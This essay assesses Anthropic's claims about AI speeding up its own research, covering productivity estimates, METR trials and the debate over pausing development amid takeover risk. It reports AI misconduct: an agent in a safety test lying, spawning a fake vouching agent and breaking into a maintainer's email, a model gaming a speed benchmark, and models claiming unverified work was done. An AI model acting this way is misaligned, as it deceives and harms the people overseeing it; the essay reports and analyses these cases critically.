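A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. If having something to gain were disqualifying, that would count against the Galway article too, because McDermott leads a research project on the kind of response that he and his colleague call urgently required. invertedpassion handles this sensibly, listing the share sale and the redactions in METR's report as caveats and then arguing from how AI companies now train their models.

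Favaro and Clark qualify each of their most striking results. This is some evidence that the essay isn't a sales pitch, since a salesman would leave the qualifications out.

| Result | Qualification | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers merge 8 times as much code per day | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity | Main text |
| Research staff estimate that AI multiplies their output by about 4 | The true figure was probably somewhat lower, and developers can overestimate such gains | Main text and footnote |
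| Claude made a small training program run about 52 times faster | The multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and real training runs do not speed up by this much | Footnote |
| Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety problem, against 23% for two researchers | The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models | Main text |
| Claude proposed a better next step than the researcher in 64% of cases | All the cases were ones where the researcher had gone off course. Where the researcher's step was already strong, models did better only about 20% of the time | Main text and footnote |

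"When AI builds itself" says that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, although the company's leaders had publicly put Claude's share of all code at 90% or more.

The 20% figure is much better evidence of candour than Favaro and Clark's concession that lines of code are a flawed measure. Any programmer would have raised that objection, but no outsider could have discovered the 20% figure, which makes the 64% look far less impressive. Still, nobody outside the company knows what other unfavourable results it may have left unpublished.

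The qualifications are also easy to miss. The eightfold figure appears near the top of the essay, many paragraphs before its caveat. In the main text, Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on whether Claude's code is now as good as a person's, but that many believe it is. A sentence in large type beside that passage calls the two "roughly at parity" without mentioning the disagreement. Someone who reads only the most prominent lines comes away with a stronger claim than the data support, although the full essay gives a careful reader a fair account of the evidence.

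Anthropic's sincerity can also be judged by its conduct. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 10 June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that, to slow recursive self-improvement, the company with the best model should not use it to develop frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He wrote that Anthropic had chosen the opposite, using its top model for its own frontier research while saying it would "sabotage others who try".

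Howard himself wants the technology opened up as widely as possible and does not want a slowdown. He objects that Anthropic does not act on its own warning. The rule might not work as he says, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. But Anthropic could follow the rule without waiting for anyone else's agreement. Favaro and Clark consider a more drastic step that would not need agreement either, a pause by one company. They write that it could begin immediately but would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would mainly change which company is in front.

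## Should a company that expects this stop building?

Some critics of "When AI builds itself" believe its warning but object to Anthropic's response. The company keeps building, and expects to pause only if its rivals verifiably pause too.

### The argument for stopping

The argument starts from Anthropic's own statements. The company acknowledges that people could lose control of AI if faults compound from one model to the next, and that it may be impossible to build tools that would show whether this is happening. One of the more hopeful possibilities in its essay is that the models would be wise enough to halt development themselves.

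Nobody has a reliable way to prevent such a loss of control. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good for these networks to become more intelligent than people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is closer than he ever believed and that we do not know how to keep it under control. He compared a person supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

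The main speaker, Paul Christiano, helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. This rewards a model for scoring well, even if it isn't trying to help. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, it lied, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

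Losing control would also be very hard to undo. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and that even a president trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

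The remaining premise is that a company owes everyone a good reason if it exposes them to a danger they have not agreed to. Critics who rely on this moral premise have to show that the danger is real, which Anthropic grants, and that the company's reason for continuing is inadequate. They don't have to prove that disaster is likely. Favaro and Clark discuss the option of one company stopping on its own in a single sentence, and they give no evidence for what they claim there.

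This argument does not depend on the most alarming forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

Until February 2026, Anthropic came close to accepting the burden of proof itself. Nolan reports that the company's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, barred it from training any model until it could guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate. When Anthropic dropped the commitment, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued.

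### Who should stop, and what

In November Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that events need not follow the trends: "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop." If recursive self-improvement arrives as soon as those trends imply, he expects it to go "quite poorly" and probably kill everyone, though he allows that it might go well.

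Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objects to the goal of full autonomy. Responding in September to new figures from Anthropic on how much of its research Claude was leading, he called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" and added, "And yes, they're doing it" (Associated Press, published as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?*, 2026). He could hold this view and still accept AI that assists researchers without replacing them.

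US Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, calling for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered, "Pause to do what?", and argued that a halt could increase the risk of a takeover (Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). His question is fair, because a pause only postpones the danger if alignment is no better understood when it ends.

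Two months later, Christiano said AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He thought better security would take at least some months, possibly six to 12.

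A lead over competitors may not let a company slow down when the danger is greatest, though companies often say they need one for this reason. If a company built a dangerously powerful model and then stopped to make it safe, an adversary could steal the model or the methods and race ahead. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, stresses that weak security would make stopping harder even after developers discovered they could not control their systems. Christiano also does not expect progress to slow on its own. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that it will slow within four years.

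The risk of his proposal depends on who else adopts it. Thieves can't steal a method that nobody has discovered, but rivals who carry on could discover it during the pause. It is also unclear when the pause would end. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes and endorses the proposal, with both security and progress on alignment as conditions for ending the pause. The alignment condition could take far longer than a year to meet. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

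Christiano admits that few people share his view. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, instead left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### Anthropic's reply

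If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its rivals would keep their chips, staff and customers and have one fewer competitor. In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark argue that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. They also warn that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The first AI able to build its own successors might then arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise, but from a less careful developer.

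Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a fuller case for continuing to build. Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its competitors would have to compete on safety too. He calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. He argued that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. If he is right, losing control becomes more likely when a careful developer stops building.

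A company at the frontier can also reveal things that nobody else knows. Mowshowitz, though alarmed, gave Anthropic credit for letting METR investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If the company had stopped in June, METR would have had no such speedup to study there, and outsiders would know less about how close the danger is.

This reply answers the moral premise. If the risk to everyone would be just as great without Anthropic, the company adds nothing to it by continuing to build, and if its presence makes others more careful, stopping would do harm. The disagreement is then mostly about whether these two conditions are true.

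Amodei has nevertheless moved some way towards his critics. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. But he asked for a slower pace, at which progress would "still seem fast", and did not propose stopping. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

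### What the reply assumes

If Anthropic stopped, the length of the delay would depend on how far ahead it is. With a six-month lead, for example, the frontier would stand still for up to six months until another company caught up. The essay gives no figure for the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says Anthropic is winning the race, but OpenAI does not seem far behind. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September, and Christiano credits systems from both companies with hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. A small lead supports Anthropic's reply.

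That estimate assumes that Anthropic's work doesn't affect how fast its rivals progress. Christiano says improvements in algorithms spread between developers even without theft. If Anthropic's discoveries help its rivals, stopping would slow them, and the world could gain more time than the size of the lead suggests.

The reply also depends on the next front-runner being less careful than Anthropic. There is some evidence that Anthropic is careful, including its decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. But OpenAI is the company most likely to take the lead next, and Coxon, who had worked at both companies, made the same accusation against each. According to Nolan, Anthropic's revised policy commits it to matching its rivals' safety efforts. If it does no more than match them, its claim that the world needs it in the lead is weak.

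Another worry is that China could take the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes even a slower pace for this reason. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide it. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or another American company would probably take the lead, so the argument about China is much stronger against a halt by every American company.

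It is unclear whether other companies would follow. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that "Elon Musk would never slow down". On 12 September, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei's call. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, so Giansiracusa may still be right about what the companies will do.

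The episode is stronger evidence against the claim that one company cannot start a wider deliberation. Amodei had only published an essay, yet his main rivals answered publicly the same day and the US president did so within two days. If one of the world's most valuable AI companies stopped building, that would be much harder to ignore. But the deliberation might not go the way critics hope. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins with AI wins. Another objection, raised in the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, is about timing: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

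### What a delay would cost

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, told a conference in September, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Huang has a financial interest in speed, but the best argument for it is that it could save lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a pause would delay cures, and many people would die waiting for them.

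About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would lead to at most 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. An AI takeover that killed all eight billion people would kill more than 130 times as many. By this rough calculation, which counts only people alive today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a takeover by about three quarters of a percentage point.

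Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". If every takeover killed everyone, a pause that removed a tenth of a 10% risk would pass this test. He does not assume that everyone would die, so the pause would have to remove more than a tenth of the risk. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand should conclude that a pause fails the test, because even removing all of that risk would not make up for the lost year.

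The medical argument is much weaker against Anthropic stopping alone, because the loss of cures depends on how much its absence would slow AI. If rivals would replace it within months, patients would get nearly the same cures at nearly the same time. In his September essay, Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

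## How much faster AI makes Anthropic's engineers

How soon AI could build its own successor depends partly on how much it helps the people who build it now. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, and its research staff say they produce four times as much as they would without AI. The two best-argued outside estimates are much lower, at about 1.5 and 2.5 times, in large part because the figures measure different things.

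### Claude's share of the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

To get this figure, Favaro and Clark count the merged lines that an automated process can trace to Claude. The remaining lines include some of Claude's work that the process misses, as well as files that other programs generate automatically, so people typed less than 20% of the merged lines by hand. This figure and the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders cite can both be right, because the leaders also count scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

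Neither measures speed. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. Claude now writes 80 of them, and the engineer spends the time saved explaining the task and checking the result. Claude's share has gone from zero to 80%, but the engineer's total output is the same.

### Eight times as much code

Code per engineer is more informative. It was flat for four years, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, puts the last three quarters on Anthropic's chart at 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times the old level.

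The essay gives the baseline once as 2021–2025 and once as 2024. If output climbed steadily through 2025 and ended the year at 2.5 times the old level, including that year raises the baseline by at most 30%. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 would still merge at least six times as much as the 2021–2025 average.

The chart divides the amount of code by the number of people who have contributed any in the past 12 months. If sales staff start merging small changes with Claude's help, they pull the average down. If occasional contributors drop out, the average rises even though nobody is working faster. Kwa thinks such changes in who contributes are unlikely to explain much. But a minority running many agents at once could account for a large part of the rise in the average, so the essay's phrase "the typical engineer" is imprecise.

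Favaro and Clark accept that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, but they point out that Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad their code. Even so, people tend to write more code when it becomes easier to produce. Programmers saved about a billion sets of changes on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software probably hasn't grown 14-fold.

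### Whether the code works

Favaro and Clark's main evidence that Claude's code works comes from Claude Code sessions at Anthropic. Another instance of Claude reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff also correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than a year earlier.

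Anthropic warns that success rates can fluctuate when people give Claude different work. A more serious weakness is that the measure relies on users to notice mistakes. Engineers who trust Claude may check its work less, and would then correct it less often even if it made just as many mistakes.

Some errors do look like successes at first. In June, Anthropic published the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It describes problems that Anthropic found in 886 everyday uses of the model by its own staff. In 41 of them Claude stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not. One user asked it to rebuild a revenue report. Claude said the new version was "verified end-to-end", but had never run it. The user ran it immediately, and it failed. If the user had taken Claude's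 word and ended the session there, a judge reading the transcript might have recorded a success.

Such cases are a small minority. Anthropic describes a few sessions that an AI grader had scored close to the median for value, and calls most of them largely successful. In one, though, Claude made a potentially destructive mistake by overwriting a change that a parallel Claude session had made. So an engineer who wants reliable code still has to check it. Line counts leave out the time this takes, and human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

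Claude now helps check code too, as an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the model's public website. Catching them beforehand would have been valuable, but the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the test can't show that Claude reviews code better than people do. For that, Anthropic would also have to count the bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed. Favaro and Clark also don't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

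Their most striking example is a clean-up in April 2026. Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The gain in speed was enormous, but the gain in value is harder to judge, because Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on this task. Favaro and Clark present it as work that would not otherwise have happened. The fixes were worth whatever the errors were costing Anthropic and its customers, which could be far less than four years of an engineer's time, or more.

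### From lines of code to output

The number of lines of code an engineer merges can rise faster than the engineer's output. In an invented example, an engineer merged 100 lines a day before AI and now merges 800. Half of the 800 are as useful as the old lines, and the other half are worth a quarter as much because they are long-winded or do things that nobody much needed. The 800 lines are then worth 400 + (400 × ¼) = 500 of the old ones, so output has increased fivefold while the number of lines has increased eightfold.

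Coding is also only part of the job. To estimate the effect on everything a researcher produces, Kwa borrows a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the researcher's total output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, such as planning and interpreting experiments, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If AI multiplies the code by eight and doesn't help with anything else, total output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and gets the square root of eight, about 2.8. With the fivefold rise in the illustration, the result would be about 2.2.

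Kwa is very uncertain about β, which strongly affects the result. The same eightfold rise gives a factor of 1.9 if coding took 30% of a researcher's time before AI, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

Another assumption, how easily code and other work can replace each other, matters much less. They may be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, or like butter and margarine, where one can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is low for shoes and high for butter and margarine. Kwa tried a range of values for it, keeping β at one half and assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

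| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If more code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding extremely productive, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The overall speed-up is about the same in both cases, partly by luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e²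 (about 7.4), which is close to eight.

These calculations treat a new line of code as equal to an old one, and Kwa considers several reasons it might not be. If AI speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly, his estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and lowers his estimate again, to between 1.8 and 2.1.

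He doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the increase. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models did not seem much wordier, so he thinks something else caused most of the later growth. He also finds it plausible that people write some code only because it now takes so little effort, or because working with AI is fun. On balance, he puts the gain from coding agents at about 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with him. His estimate leaves out any help with work other than code. If AI also made people 1.3 times as productive at that work, his basic result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

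### What employees report

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Respondents compared how much they produced using Mythos Preview with how much they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic had already reported a geometric mean of about four in the Mythos Preview system card, and noted that the answers varied widely. Very high answers affect a geometric mean less than they affect an ordinary average.

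Between February and April 2026, METR conducted a more detailed survey of 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big AI companies. METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The survey also asked about the value of their work in three different ways, and the median gains were between 1.4 and 2 times.

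METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about speed on the tasks they do now, including tasks they took on only because AI made them easy. In March, Anthropic tried to prevent this by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but people answering quickly on Slack may not have made that adjustment. If they didn't, and if their gains in speed exceeded their gains in value by as much as in METR's sample, a fourfold gain in speed would correspond to a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value. Kwa's estimate falls within that range, although he based it on counts of code.

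This conversion is rough, because METR's respondents were not a representative group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. Their answers may also have been too high. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about its earlier research on how people misjudge these gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

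Anthropic has seen its employees overestimate what a new model had done. In the first weeks after they began using Mythos Preview, several people said it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Staff were also still new to the model when they answered the March poll. METR (2026) had found that a previous staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because its sample was small.

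Records of actual work avoid some of the problems with memory. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and a researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times the actual time for one person to 13 times for another. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. They cover only tasks that people chose to do with Claude Code, and, as with the four-year estimate for the API fixes, people might never have done some of the work by hand.

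### The case against a fourfold speed-up

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, responded to the poll in April, before the essay appeared. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* begins from the problem that "productivity uplift" could mean several things:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** how much faster all employees would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are now with it.
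- **Parallel labour acceleration:** how many times more employees the company would need, without AI, to do as well.
- **Current work acceleration:** how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI:** for example, the proportion of lines it wrote.

The same number means very different things under these definitions. Four times as many employees are less useful than employees who work four times as fast, because a larger team has to divide the work and coordinate. Measuring the speedup on last week's work also inflates the result, because people choose their tasks with AI's strengths in mind.

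Redwood Research considers a fourfold serial acceleration very unlikely. AI would have to help as much as if everyone at Anthropic did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the speedup is about 1.55 times overall and 1.75 times for research engineering. It also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Redwood did not measure those employees' views, so its belief is weaker evidence than a good survey of them would be.

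Kwa's formula supports rejecting the fourfold figure. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, code output would have to rise 16-fold for total output to rise fourfold. That is twice the increase Anthropic measured. With the measured increase, total output would rise fourfold only if AI also helped a great deal with other work.

The formula is harder to reconcile with Redwood's own guess. For total output to rise only 1.55 times, the code an engineer now merges would have to be worth just 2.4 times as much as before, which makes each extra line worth about a fifth of an old one. This is possible, since Kwa discusses code worth between 5% and 20% as much as normal code. But nearly all of the extra code would have to be of that kind, or coding would have to be a smaller part of the job than he assumes. Anthropic could investigate this by taking a random sample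 of merged changes and asking experienced engineers what each was worth.

Redwood wants a better answer because, if the fourfold figure is right, its median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. AI progress as a whole would speed up less than fourfold, because researchers also need chips to run their experiments. Redwood estimates that research progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55, so making labour four times as fast makes research about 2.15 times as fast. It attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

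Anthropic also says that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace of progress. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what its staff reported. Redwood Research thinks a gain of about five times would be enough. It also believes that Anthropic overstates how much AI helps its staff and greatly understates how much that help would speed up progress.

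### METR's trials with developers

People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers to work on software projects they already knew well. As Willison describes, METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

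This trial is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because the tools were far weaker than today's and some participants had little experience with them. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed by a wide margin, and Favaro and Clark cite METR's research on this when they qualify their poll.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, which is a small gain compared with any of the estimates for Anthropic. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

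METR does not trust these numbers, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

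METR concludes that the true gain was probably larger than it measured, but it can't say by how much. The trial also predates Mythos Preview, and open-source developers do different work from researchers at an AI company. The trial therefore can't settle whether Redwood's estimate or Kwa's is closer for Anthropic.

### A trial that would settle the matter

METR has suggested several ways to fix its study design. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding some back, but the study would then measure only how fast people complete tasks that someone else chose. It could pay more for a shorter, more intensive experiment. Or it could assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial, which would make it pointless to hold back particular tasks but might drive away even more of the keenest AI users.

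An experiment inside Anthropic could avoid that last problem, because the company can ask all its employees to take part. It would have to randomly assign whole teams to work without AI for a month or two, since an engineer without Claude would still benefit from code that Claude had written for a teammate. The other teams would continue as usual. Senior staff who did not know which teams had used Claude would then judge the value of each team's results, without counting lines of code. If the teams without AI produced a quarter as much value as the others, that would match the poll's estimate. About 40% as much would match Kwa's estimate, and about 65% would match Redwood's.

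The longer Anthropic waits to run the trial, the more out of practice its engineers will be at coding without Claude. An employee quoted in the essay had not written any code for about five months. Such an employee would work more slowly without Claude than they did before AI arrived, so the trial would measure dependence on AI as well as its benefit. A few weeks of practice before the measurements began would reduce the problem.

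Anthropic would lose a lot of work by running the experiment, but it could absorb the loss. If its employees are right that AI quadruples their output, taking Claude away from a tenth of the teams for a month would reduce the company's output that month by 7.5%. If Redwood is right, the reduction would be less than 4%.

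## Whether Claude can do research and choose what to research

Anthropic would need more than faster engineers to get to a system that develops its own successor. Claude would also have to do research and eventually decide what to research. Favaro and Clark report three experiments on this, and people chose the problem in all three.

### Making a small training program faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small language model and asks for a faster version. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The Mythos Preview system card also lists speedups of 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 and 34 times for Opus 4.6. A skilled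 person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

If the original takes 52 minutes to run, Opus 4 cuts that to about 17 minutes, a person can cut it to 13 in a working day, Opus 4.6 cuts it to a minute and a half, and Mythos Preview cuts it to one minute. Going from a 34-fold to a 52-fold speedup saves only about half a minute, because Opus 4.6 had already removed 97% of the running time.

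Favaro and Clark acknowledge that these figures don't show how much faster Anthropic can train Claude. Anthropic spends heavily on training and has good reason to remove obvious waste from its own programs, so Claude would find much less to improve there. A frontier training run also uses many chips, and faster calculation on each chip doesn't shorten the time they spend waiting for data from one another. If Claude had made real training 52 times faster, Anthropic could train the same model in the same time with about 2% of the chips.

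Comparing the models with each other is more useful than comparing them with people, since the models all started from the same program. Favaro and Clark call Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, but the reference figure covers only what a person achieves in a day, and Anthropic gives no figure for a week. For a related task, speeding up a small routine that runs on a specialised chip, Anthropic does equate a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview's best result was 399-fold. On a task that involved writing a compiler, Mythos Preview passed 77% of the harder tests, short of the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours.

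Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured almost nothing. Anthropic excluded such runs, and people checked the top-scoring runs by hand. Something similar happened in ordinary work at the company when a user asked the model to speed up some code. It ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky timing. Its notes gave a stable median of 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. The notes show that it had recognized the gain as luck. It could therefore judge which result to trust, which is part of research taste, but it still pursued the better-looking number.

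People usually do this kind of work together with a model. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares only these two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with using no AI. But it does measure how much human time a better model saves, which Anthropic's test does not.

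### Nine agents and an open problem

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that had to invent methods as well as tune them. The agents worked on a problem from alignment research. People may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The stronger model may copy the weak model's mistakes, or it may learn the intended task and do better than its teacher.

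Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models from the Qwen family, one about eight times the size of the other. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and has to say which one is better. The weak model labels a set of examples, and the strong model trains on those labels without seeing the correct ones. The researchers also trained the strong model on the correct labels, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher. The performance gap is the difference between this ceiling and the weak model's own score, and they measure the share of it that a method recovers:

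Share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, W is the weak model's score, and C is the ceiling. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a method that raised the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own computing environment, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a common store of code, and a server that scored submitted solutions. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

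Many of their ideas were simple, though some struck the researchers as alien. One method, Overlap Density, uses the strong model's internal representations to find examples that resemble each other. It ranks an example higher if the weak model gave similar examples the same label. The strong model then trains only on the higher-ranked half. This recovered 75% of the gap, more than three times as much as the best human result.

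The two sides did not compete on equal terms. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Nobody has run a fairer comparison, which would give two people several months and the same freedom.

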